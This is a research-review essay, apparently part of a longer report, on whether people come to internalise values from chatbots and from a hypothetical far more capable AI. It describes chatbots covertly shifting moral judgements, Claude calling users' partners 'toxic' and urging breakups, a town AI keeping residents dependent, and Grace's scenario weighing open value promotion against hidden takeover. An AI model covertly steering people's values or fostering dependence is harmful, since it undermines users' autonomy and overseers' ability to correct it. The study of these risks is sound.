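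Three of the conditions were present before the person met the group: lasting tension or frustration, a habit of seeking religious solutions to problems, and a sense of being a religious seeker. The others arose around the time of that meeting. The person had reached a turning point, such as losing a job or moving to a new town. They formed close ties with members, had few or weak ties to outsiders who might object, and then spent a lot of time with the group, often by moving in. Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion was largely a matter of "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

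Later evidence best supports the part about friends. Stark and William Bainbridge reported in 1980 that Mormon missionaries in one American state won about one convert for every thousand households they called on without an introduction. When the first meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half the people joined. Part of this gap must come from selection, since someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is already interested. David Snow and Cynthia Phillips, who studied an American Buddhist movement, reported the same year that close ties and intensive contact mattered, but they doubted that converts had to be frustrated beforehand. Converts' new beliefs may lead them to see their old lives as unhappy.

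Even intensive contact with a group fails to convert most people. Eileen Barker studied about a thousand people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in and around London in 1979. Roughly nine in ten did not join, and most who joined left within two years. This is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that such groups can brainwash anyone who attends, and it suggests that many converts had identified with the members without internalising their beliefs.

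Values adopted from a group can last for decades if people keep living among others who share them. In the 1930s Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington, a liberal women's college in Vermont, many of whom came from wealthy conservative families. Most became more liberal the longer they stayed, and most were still liberal when Newcomb traced them more than 20 years later. Those who had moved back towards their parents' politics had often married conservative men. The women had chosen their own husbands and friends, and their values may have influenced those choices, so Newcomb could not fully isolate the effect of their company on their values.

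## Studies of whether AI use changes what people value

Newcomb followed his Bennington students for more than 20 years, but people have used AI chatbots in large numbers only since late 2022, so nobody yet knows how decades of use would affect their values. The experiments on political persuasion measured attitudes to policies and candidates. A few studies have examined moral judgements, which are closer to values, but none has applied all three tests of internalisation: persistence, transfer to new cases and endorsement.

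### Moral judgements after a five-minute chat

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct experiment, which is also one of the smallest. The paper reports results for 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the behaviour was and how much punishment it deserved.

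After each scene, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the scene again, and 47 of them rated all eight scenes once more about two weeks later.

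The chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked one of the two directions at random.

| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
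| Chatbot talked about something else (47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes seem to have lasted and even grown a little, but the way the chatbot chose its direction allows another explanation, regression to the mean. A rating reflects a person's settled view plus some chance, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading. Chance has probably helped to raise an unusually high rating, so the next one will tend to be lower even if nothing happens in between. Suppose a student would normally give the manager a 6, but gives him an 8 because she is annoyed with her own boss that day. Two weeks later she gives him a 6. If she had talked to the persuasive chatbot, this would look like successful persuasion. The chatbot argued against both high and low ratings, so it always pushed in the direction that ratings tend to move anyway.

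Teng and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the neutral conversations by whether the first rating was above or below 5. They compared the higher group with conversations in which the chatbot had pushed ratings down, and the lower group with those in which it had pushed them up. Just after the chat, ratings had moved only where the chatbot had pushed them, which is fairly good evidence that it had an immediate effect.

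The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral group had fallen too, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings the chatbot had argued down stayed about where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups had narrowed. Their check compares each rating only with the next. To measure how much of the effect remained, they would need to compare the full change from first rating to last in the two groups.

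The study also reports an overall index on which the persuasive chats still scored higher than the neutral ones after two weeks, but the way the index is calculated favours the persuasive chats. If one rating rises from 3 to 4 and another falls from 7 to 6, both changes count as successes after persuasive chats, and the average score is (1/3 + 1/7)/2, or about 0.24. After neutral chats, the fall counts as negative, so the average is about 0.10. The persuasive chatbot could therefore score higher even if it had no effect. A future experiment could avoid this problem by choosing the direction of persuasion with a coin toss.

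The question about punishment came closest to testing transfer, since the chatbot had no instructions to influence it. Just after the chat, punishment ratings had moved slightly in the direction the chatbot had pushed. Two weeks later, this overall effect had disappeared. Among people pushed towards strictness, ratings were higher at the follow-up than at the start (4.25 compared with 3.23), but those pushed towards leniency showed no clear change at any point.

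Teng and colleagues point out that punishment is a separate judgement that people base on earlier judgements about blame. Even so, a value should guide judgements that nobody has tried to change. Someone who had come to care more about fairness at work would probably want something done about the manager, and would also object to a coach who favoured his nephew. The experiment included no new scenes like the one with the coach.

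Some of the changes may have been in participants' beliefs about the cases rather than in their values. The chatbot was instructed to raise mitigating points, such as pressure on the person, missing information and whether the harm could be undone. A participant might judge the manager less harshly because she now imagines that he had no better candidate, even though she cares about fairness as much as before.

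Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is indirect evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it. If participants didn't notice, they had no chance to reject the change knowing what had caused it, so the experiment did not test whether they would endorse it.

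### Verdicts with and without reasons

People can't apply a value to new cases without some idea of why it matters, so it is useful to know whether they follow an AI's moral reasons or only its verdicts. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 adults moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answer, four of them before the participant's turn. Others, before answering, heard a recorded robotic voice that they believed was an AI. The voice gave either that unpopular answer alone or the answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

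The voice that gave reasons moved answers much further than the one that didn't (a difference of 0.80 SD), and it influenced people about as much as the group of actors did. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that a bare recommendation from ChatGPT also changed whether people thought it right to sacrifice one person to save five. People who follow a bare recommendation may simply be treating the AI as an expert. Participants in the first experiment may also have deferred to the AI only briefly, since they answered aloud straight after it.

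### Signs of borrowed values in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose what a chatbot argues for, but most people who discuss moral questions with an AI bring their own problems to it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and classify the conversations. One model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one graded the rest.

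Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion", in which a person's judgements stop reflecting their own values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear it. An AI pressures the person, without their realising it, into the view that economic needs come first.

A person could also reach that view by hearing a good argument, which would be moral learning. Sharma and colleagues distinguish the cases mainly by who does the judging. A conversation gets the lowest grade of concern if the AI offers several perspectives and helps the person work out what they value. It gets a moderate grade if the person regularly asks the AI to rule on right and wrong, such as whether they are a good person. It gets the highest grade if they hand over moral judgement to the AI altogether, for example by saying that they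 trust only its ethical guidance.

These grades measure the potential for distortion. The researchers also looked for evidence that distortion had actually happened, such as regret or resentment at having listened to the AI.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for value distortion. In a typical case, someone repeatedly asked whether their partner was manipulating them. Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the person to leave, and the person rarely argued back. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average, so training on those ratings could make this behavior worse.

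The researchers found no case in that week's conversations where value distortion had clearly happened. They found signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations that people had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent that people had acted against their own values. The second group included people who had sent messages Claude wrote for them and then said things like "it wasn't me".

The method relies on regret to identify value distortion, so finding no cases doesn't show that people's values were unaffected. It can find people who followed an AI's judgement and later rejected it. But someone who had fully adopted one of Claude's values would be content with it and show no regret, as would someone who had learned something worthwhile. The method therefore can't detect internalisation or distinguish it from moral learning.

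The researchers saw each transcript in isolation, so they could not check whether a judgement lasted until the next month or affected a different decision. People who regret taking advice may also never go back and tell the AI. A better study would follow the same people over time and ask them about moral questions they had never discussed with the AI.

### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI can also influence people by helping them write about an issue, without discussing it with them. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

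*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while an AI assistant suggested phrases in favour of it, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments in a list had less effect. About 30 per cent of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their views shifted too.

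The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured people's opinions weeks beforehand to see how far each person moved. They also warned some participants in advance that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards, but neither made any difference. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," one of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American.

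Some people kept their new opinion after learning that the assistant was biased, which looks a little like endorsement. But most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had affected their thinking, so they were keeping an opinion they believed they had reached by themselves. To test endorsement, the researchers would have to show each person their earlier answer, explain what had probably changed it and ask which answer they preferred.

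*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study based on interviews and observation, reports that people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A writer can therefore approve every sentence and still end up with a one-sided essay she would not have written alone, which may help explain why people don't notice the assistant's influence.

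Williams-Ceci's team offers three possible explanations for the change in attitude. Two are cognitive dissonance and self-perception, which psychologists also use to explain the experiments with forbidden toys. The third is that writing may bring one side's arguments to mind. This explanation fits best with the 39-laboratory replication on tuition fees, where feeling free to refuse made no difference. If it is right, the effect should weaken as people forget the arguments. The experiments measured only short-term effects on attitudes to particular issues.

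### The lock-in hypothesis

People also influence AI, because developers train new models on what people write and which answers they prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models and users could therefore reinforce each other's views until most alternatives disappear.

Their mathematical model shows how this might happen. Suppose 100 users and one AI are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round:

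1. every user collects some imperfect evidence of their own;
2. the AI learns every user's current view and combines them;
3. every user hears the AI's combined view and updates their own.

The users' mistake is to treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier views. They count the same evidence twice, the AI learns the result, and the cycle repeats. Each time old evidence goes from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

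number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 would mean trusting the other's view as much as one's own.

After 50 trips, old evidence has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, of its original weight if the product is 0.9, but 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 times, its original weight if the product is 1.1. In the second case, early errors outweigh everything people learn later, and the whole group grows increasingly confident in a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1.

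Real trust probably doesn't work so neatly. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and an AI's independent sources of knowledge work in the other direction. The model also assumes there is a right answer, which many disagreements about values may not have. Even without one, people could still lose the variety of views they started with.

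The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, which held opinions taken from ChangeMyView. The agents consulted an "authority" that summarised their own views, and on all four topics their opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation can't show how much people would trust it.

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with OpenAI's models and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over about a year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. It also turned downward at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of variety showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

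The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People's messages to a chatbot are also a poor measure of their values, since a religious person might stop asking GPT-4 about religion simply because she finds its answers dull.

Laboratory work gives firmer support for one part of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs and almost never when it matched. But this task tested perception, and people may change their perceptual judgements more easily than their values.

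Even if the hypothesis is right, the loop would mainly strengthen views that users already had. It could explain people becoming more alike and more certain, but not people adopting aims that only the AI had to begin with.

### Children, robots and chatbots

Children might adopt an AI's values more readily than adults do, since their own are still forming. The best-known evidence predates modern chatbots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) asked people which of three lines matched another in length, a task with an obvious right answer. Three small humanoid robots answered first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

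The 20 adults who sat with the robots did as well as adults who worked alone, but another 20 adults made more mistakes when three people gave the wrong answers. The 22 children aged seven to nine who sat with the robots did worse than children who worked alone, and 74 per cent of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

The groups were small, and the researchers didn't test how far children would follow other children. The children answered aloud in front of the robots and may have assumed that the adult in charge trusted the robots. The children could have been complying, giving the wrong answer while knowing the right one.

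Newer studies make the difference between children and adults less clear. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) describe 22 secondary-school students who worked on a geometry problem with a talking robot. All of them had found evidence for the correct solution, but the robot defended a wrong one. Three agreed with it at once, 11 more agreed after a debate, and eight never agreed. The study had no human tutor for comparison, so it cannot rule out that some students would have given in to anyone who argued confidently. The researchers also note that adults have resisted robots in many earlier experiments, but not all. Adults did follow an AI's lead in the experiments on moral dilemmas. Those in Vollmer's study may have resisted the robots because they could see the right answer for themselves.

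Younger children have a further disadvantage with chatbots, which is that they may not recognise a chatbot's limits. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of research on how children treat chatbots as human, found that some older children recognised these limits, for example from the chatbot's disclaimers, but found no sign of this among the youngest, at the stage that usually ends at about seven. In other studies, children switched between treating the AI as a friend who deserved respect and treating it as an object they could order about.

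None of this research tested whether children come to share a chatbot's values. Researchers could test this by adapting Kochanska's sessions with toddlers. A chatbot could ask a child to tidy up and leave the best toys alone, and researchers could then remove the chatbot from the room and see whether the child still complied.

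## Whether people would internalise the values of a far more capable AI

Nobody can run an experiment with an AI far more capable than any that exists, so claims about how it would affect people's values have to rest on comparisons. The obvious one is with childhood. Nearly everyone once depended on adults who knew more and could do more than they could, and came to share some of those adults' values. The argument from development extends this to AI:

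1. People take on values from agents they depend on, trust and see as more able than themselves.
2. A far more capable AI would stand in that relation to most adults.
3. A wider gap in ability strengthens the process.
4. The AI's values are ones that a human mind can hold.

If all four premises are true, most adults who live with such an AI would adopt some of its values as their own. If the premise about the gap is false, the AI might have no more influence than a parent or an admired teacher.

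The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, though parts of it have published defenders. Developmental psychologists defend the premise about dependence and trust, but mainly for children. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that AI could take a parent's place. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, according to Fortune (2025). Hinton wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, because a baby's control over its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. His analogy is about people influencing the AI, and he doesn't argue that they would adopt its values. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks whether powerful AIs could invent a religion and convert millions of people to it, but only as one example of what might go wrong. The premise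 about the gap is reconstructed from research on experts and prestige. The premise that people could hold the AI's values usually goes unstated.

Most writers who compare AI to a family member make it the child. Noema's *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?* suggests teaching AIs filial piety, or reverence for one's parents. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, thinks AI researchers could learn from how caregivers pass on values to children who may later reject them. These writers ask how an AI would get its values from people. The argument from development reverses the roles and starts once the AI is more capable than people. Both could happen in turn, as when a woman of 80 lets the son she brought up run her finances, though she may do that for years without adopting his politics.

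### Parents pass on only part of what they value

Parents have nearly every advantage listed in the argument, yet their children still disagree with them. According to research cited in *Why Some Adolescents Are Open To Their Parents' Political Communication*, adolescents' social and political views typically match their parents' only moderately or weakly, except for which party they support. Teenagers often report views closer to what they think their parents believe than to what their parents actually believe. People might likewise feel that they share an AI's values when they share only their guess about what those values are.

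A twin study suggests that parents' influence may also fade with distance (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009, *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*).

The strongest reason to think an AI could keep its influence where parents lose theirs is that people never have to leave it behind. An assistant can stay with a student through university, her first job and her marriage, as her tutor, news source and confidant. If parents lose influence because their children move out, the AI would keep its influence. But if they lose it because adults choose friends and ideas that suit their own temperament, the AI's constant presence would help much less. The twin data can't show which explanation is right, because people who leave home at 20 differ in other ways from those who stay.

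### Adults have values already

Unlike a four-year-old, who has few settled values and little reason to question her mother's motives, an adult has decades of commitments and can ask who benefits from a piece of advice.

Some adults treat current AI systems as an authority. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. The researchers compare deferring to an AI with the way children defer to parents, and don't regard deference as harmful in itself. This behaviour was rare. But the potential for distortion of people's beliefs, value judgements or actions was greatest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people's values matter most. It was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of those conversations, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

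Most people seem warier. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reviews evidence that people are reluctant to let an AI make moral decisions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) show through an experiment how people's existing values affect whom they listen to. They measured the values of 121 adults and gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared about less. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option.

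People chose the third adviser most often, in 40 per cent of cases, when asked which one they would consult. The third adviser might tell someone who puts family first that the extra money from the promotion is a way of caring for the children. When people imagined using the advisers for new tasks, they rejected all three in 12 per cent of choices about consulting one, and in 38 per cent of choices about letting one act on their behalf.

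This is evidence against the premise that adults would treat an AI as a child treats a parent, because people seem to have judged the advisers partly by values they already held. It also suggests that an AI may not need to change those values to persuade people. If people like an adviser that appeals to their moral values while recommending something they would otherwise have turned down, the town's system could persuade Ruth by arguing that the handover would free the council to govern better.

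Wariness protects people only when they notice that an AI's output carries a value. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes "implicit value transmission", in which people take an AI's output for neutral information and absorb the values built into it. Suppose the council asks the system each year to rank ten ways of spending £50,000, and the system always ranks them by the number of people helped per pound. After a decade, councillors may assume that spending well means helping the most people per pound, and the town's one small theatre may have closed without anybody arguing against theatres. Decisions the councillors made without a ranking, such as where they gave their own money, would show whether they had internalised the value.

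### Does a wider gap help?

The more capable another party is relative to them, the more reason people have to defer to it on questions of fact. In a study of 22 students who debated a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong answer, González-Oliveras and colleagues saw signs that the students who gave in had become less sure of themselves and more trusting of the robot during the debate. The researchers suggest, as an idea for future research, that students who think they are good at mathematics may resist better, but this concerns confidence in mathematics rather than in one's values.

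It is much less clear that people defer more on values as the gap in ability widens. For about two decades, chess players have studied programs that can beat any human and have taken opening moves from them, but they still want much the same things from a game. Greater ability gives people a reason to copy a system's methods, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to change their goals.

Teng and colleagues suggest that AI may already have a more lasting influence on people than other people do. They note that the effects of social conformity usually fade within about three days, while the moral judgements in their experiment still differed after two weeks. But their evidence for a lasting effect was weak, and the difference may not be due to AI, because a five-minute conversation full of arguments also differs from social conformity in other ways.

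A wider gap in capability could even weaken an AI's influence. *Cultural transmission and religious belief* explains that people learn from those who resemble them, as well as from those who are successful and have high status. A novice climber learns more from watching the best climber at her gym than from watching a mountain goat. As an AI grows more capable, it becomes more successful but less like us, so its influence might peak while it is still recognisably similar to a person.

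The best reply is that an AI's likeness to people may matter less than their familiarity with it. *Who will you imitate?* cites research in which three-year-olds preferred to trust humans over robots, while seven-year-olds tended to prefer robots. In the early 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee alongside their infant son, Donald, to see whether it would develop human abilities. It picked up some human habits but never learned to talk, and Donald began to copy its barks. Grindal (2026), in *Our children risk learning to be human from a machine*, uses this experiment to warn about AI companions. Donald's barking is evidence that a child can copy another species, but it also counts against the premise that people copy those more capable than themselves, since people regarded the chimpanzee as less capable than Donald.

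An AI would also find it hard to make the kind of sacrifice that, on Henrich's account, shows learners that someone means what they say. *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* gives the example of people being more likely to install solar panels if those who recommended them had panels too. The system in the town could, as a sacrifice, let the council switch it off for a week every year. But residents could not tell whether it lost anything by this, because it might still be running in other towns, and the sacrifices of a more capable AI would be even harder to judge.

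### Care

Parents usually love their children, and warmth seems to help children adopt their parents' rules. Gopnik describes care as extending one's own interests to include another's, without expecting anything back. In her account, a parent turns a creature that can't make its own decisions into one that can. An AI with its own aims might not aim to help people make their own decisions, and the town's system benefits from residents who can't manage without it.

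One reply is that a child responds to the care she perceives, and a machine can seem caring. People in the four-week trial grew more attached to the warmer versions of Llama, whether or not those versions felt any warmth. An AI could also explain how an action hurts someone, as Hoffman recommended to parents, without ever losing its temper.

This reply works as long as the care looks real. A resident who found that the system had discouraged her from learning to run the pumps would have reason to doubt everything it had taught her. Keeping people dependent also conflicts with getting them to internalise a value, because too much pressure can prevent internalisation. A system that wanted residents to hold its values for themselves would have to let them make some decisions it disliked.

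### Values a human mind can hold

Even people who depend on an AI and trust it completely can't adopt its values if nothing in human nature responds to those values.

*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man". The page argues that the attempt failed because human psychology is less malleable than Soviet leaders thought. A state that controlled schools, newspapers and careers for seventy years could not make people stop favouring their own families.

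But communist rule could change less demanding values. In 2007 the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported that, after German reunification, East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after accounting for what each group stood to gain. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest, and they calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear. Human nature apparently limits which values a powerful teacher can instil, but still allows a wide range. The Soviet case is also evidence only of what human teachers could do.

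An AI's aims might lie beyond what people can understand. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines that ants had made humans serve them. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. In other stories, a fungus kills whole colonies, and the humans who understand infection can't tell the ants about it.

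Conitzer asks how the weaker party could get the stronger one to do what it wants. His example, when reversed, also casts doubt on whether the weaker party could adopt the stronger one's aims. A botanist who wants to save a rare orchid for science could lay a trail of sugar so that ants carry its seeds to better soil. The ants would do what she hoped, but they wouldn't care about the orchid, because an ant has no concept of a species or of science. If an AI were as far above us as the botanist is above the ants, people might serve its aims without being able to hold or even state them.

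One objection to this conclusion is that the gap between people and a far more capable AI may be smaller than the one between ants and humans, because people have language and could learn with the AI's help. Conitzer finds it somewhat plausible that people could follow a very capable AI if they made enough effort. But he sees no reason to be confident that people can understand everything important, and he notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

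People can also devote themselves to purposes they don't understand. Many believers have given their lives to the will of a God whose plans they consider beyond human understanding. But their devotion is a commitment to obey or trust. A resident who wanted "whatever the system wants" would have to ask it what to do in every new case, so her devotion would fail the test of transfer. Kelman would probably have called such devotion identification.

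Third, the AI could give people a simpler goal in place of its own. People readily come to care about scores that someone else designed, such as daily step counts or university rankings, often more than they care about the health or learning behind them. An AI whose real aim was something incomprehensible to do with computation could teach the town to take pride in 100 per cent uptime. Residents' commitment to that value could then pass all three tests of internalisation.

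If people in a town came to care about uptime for its own sake, they would still not share the AI system's aim, and the difference might eventually cause trouble for both. They might refuse to let the system shut down an old pumping station, even when its aim required it. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about AIs that people train to love them. Natural selection favoured humans who had many descendants, but humans ended up caring about things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex and sweet food.

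How much this matters depends on where the AI's aims come from. An AI that learned most of its values from human writing might aim for things people already understand, such as order, knowledge or its own survival. People could easily adopt those values.

### Other relationships between unequals

Parent and child is only one model of how the less capable respond to the more capable, and other models lead to different predictions.

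| Relationship | What carries over to a far more capable AI | What may not carry over | What the weaker party usually takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | Long dependence, and trust built up over years | Love, a shared species, and a learner with few values of their own | Some values, in part |
| Expert and layperson | A large gap in knowledge and a good reason to defer | A narrow subject, and other experts who can check | Beliefs about facts |
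| Missionary and convert | An adult with existing values, and a deliberate attempt to change them | A teacher who lives by the creed, and a community to join | New values, in a minority |
| Conqueror and subject | Power that does not need consent | A need for the subjects' labour and taxes | Obedience at first, and sometimes a language or religion over generations |
| Owner and domestic animal | Aims that the weaker party may be unable to grasp | Animals can't discuss their position | Habits and attachment |

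The comparison with experts fits how most people use AI now. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people deciding whether to defer to an AI should treat its recommendation as part of their total evidence, which keeps them thinking about the question themselves. On this view, a resident would accept the system's figures on leaks but still decide for herself how much self-government is worth. Similarly, a doctor may know which drug will add a year to a patient's life but have no special authority on whether that year is worth the side effects.

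Missionary work is the closest precedent for an AI trying to change adults' values, because missionaries also try to change people who already have a way of life. Most people whom missionaries approach do not join, and those who do usually have friends in the group, which suggests that an AI would struggle too. An AI could imitate many friends at once, but converts also gain neighbours who bring them food when they are ill. An AI might do better if it persuaded a few people in a community first and let them recruit the rest.

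Power alone does not determine whose values prevail after a conquest. Many peoples eventually adopted their conquerors' religion. But in 1295 Ghazan, the Mongol ruler of Persia, converted to Islam, the religion of most of his subjects, less than forty years after a Mongol army sacked Baghdad. Conquerors lived among the people they ruled and depended on them to run the country. An AI that did not depend on people would have less reason to adopt their values or to teach them its own.

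If the gap in ability between AI and people is as wide as Conitzer imagines, domestic animals are the best comparison. A sheepdog works hard and is fond of the farmer, but it doesn't share the farmer's interest in selling wool. People have also changed what dogs want by breeding from the ones that liked to herd, so the dog's desires serve the farmer's aims. An AI that controlled people's surroundings for long enough might change human desires in the same way, by rewarding the ones that were useful to it.

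These comparisons count against the premise that a wider gap in capability makes people adopt more of the stronger party's values. Parents, missionaries and conquerors pass on values to other people, whose minds are like their own. The gap is widest between owners and their animals, and although training and affection can change an animal's behaviour a great deal, the animal doesn't come to share its owner's goals.

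### Shifting values without taking over

An AI might achieve a good deal without anyone internalising its deepest aims. Katja Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, points out that people's tastes have varied enormously over time, from small moustaches and opera to rock and roll. Even if people's deepest values stay the same, an AI with unusual preferences could try to shift their other tastes.

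Grace's example is an AI that values red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag with both on it and say the flag stands for a popular cause. It could invent an emoji, or a slang word for things that happen near red stripes. If it talks to billions of people every day, it could treat the value as something everyone already accepts, or imply that fashionable people hold it.

Grace argues that an AI may do better by persuading people to support its aims than by hiding them until it can seize control. Suppose an AI that values stripes has a one in a thousand chance of taking over the world and devoting everything to them. On average, that gives stripes 0.1 per cent of the world's resources. If the AI instead has an even chance of persuading people to put 1 per cent of their resources into striped things, the average is 0.5 per cent, five times as much.

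If Grace is right, we should expect AIs to promote their values openly well before any of them could take over. That would make them easier to notice than AIs that hid their values and waited. But an AI that openly promoted stripes would also be easy to correct, because its developers could retrain it the next week. A human with odd tastes doesn't face that risk. The strategy therefore suits an AI whose developers don't mind its preferences or can't tell where the fashion came from.

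Grace limits the claim to surface values, meaning what people want as a means to something else or because of their circumstances. Someone who waves the flag cares about the cause and would happily wave a blue one. The narrower claim is easier to defend than the argument from development, since it requires neither dependence nor trust, but it establishes less. Grace also allows that the result might be harmless, since both sides gain if people enjoy their new symbols and the AI enjoys the stripes. One reader of *Partial value takeover without world takeover* replied that this depends on how "grabby" the AI's values are. People who want other things can share the world with an AI that is content with a lot of stripes, but not with one that wants everyone to spend all their time painting them.

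### Change through newcomers

Societies often change because people with old values die and people with new ones grow up. Arguments about whether adults would change their minds can leave this out. Gopnik notes that each generation faces slightly different surroundings and has to work out different values and norms. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the "substrate" through which people form the values they bring to politics and the economy. If AI systems supply much of the culture that children grow up with, they could affect the next generation's values even if they persuade no adults.

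Suppose that each year 150 of the town's 10,000 residents (1.5 per cent) die or move away, and 150 newcomers, who are either young people or new arrivals, replace them. Suppose also that 30 per cent of newcomers hold a value they learned from the system, that no existing resident ever adopts it, and that only the original residents leave.

newcomers after 20 years = 20 × 150 = 3,000
newcomers who hold the value = 0.30 × 3,000 = 900, or 9 per cent of the town

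If newcomers leave at the same rate as everyone else, the figure is slightly lower, about 8 per cent. Either way, the value cannot spread beyond 30 per cent of the town unless adults adopt it or later newcomers are more likely to do so.

| Share of newcomers who hold the value | Share of the town after 20 years | Share of the town after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 per cent | 6 per cent |
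| 30 per cent | 9 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 18 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 27 per cent | 54 per cent |

Even when nearly every newcomer holds the new value, it takes almost 40 years for a majority of the town to hold it. But 9 per cent of voters can be enough to decide a close vote. Suppose 4,600 of the town's 10,000 voters would otherwise vote for the handover, including 414 of the 900 newcomers. If the new value makes the other 486 newcomers vote yes too, the total rises to 5,086 and the handover passes.

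The weakest assumption is that newcomers keep the value. If half of those who acquired it as children drop it in their twenties, as the findings on people who leave home suggest they might, it reaches only 4.5 per cent of the town. This again depends on whether the AI stays with them.

AI could also slow this kind of change down. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models people whose personal AI assistants keep a record of their values. Friends and experience change a person's values, while the assistant pulls the person towards the values it has recorded. If it updates its record slowly, it pulls them back towards values they used to hold. The model isn't based on observations of real users, but it describes how an AI with no aims of its own could make adults' values slower to change. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*,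 where culture made by and for machines changes too fast for people to understand. People would then struggle to internalise that culture's values.

### Obedience, loyalty and refusal

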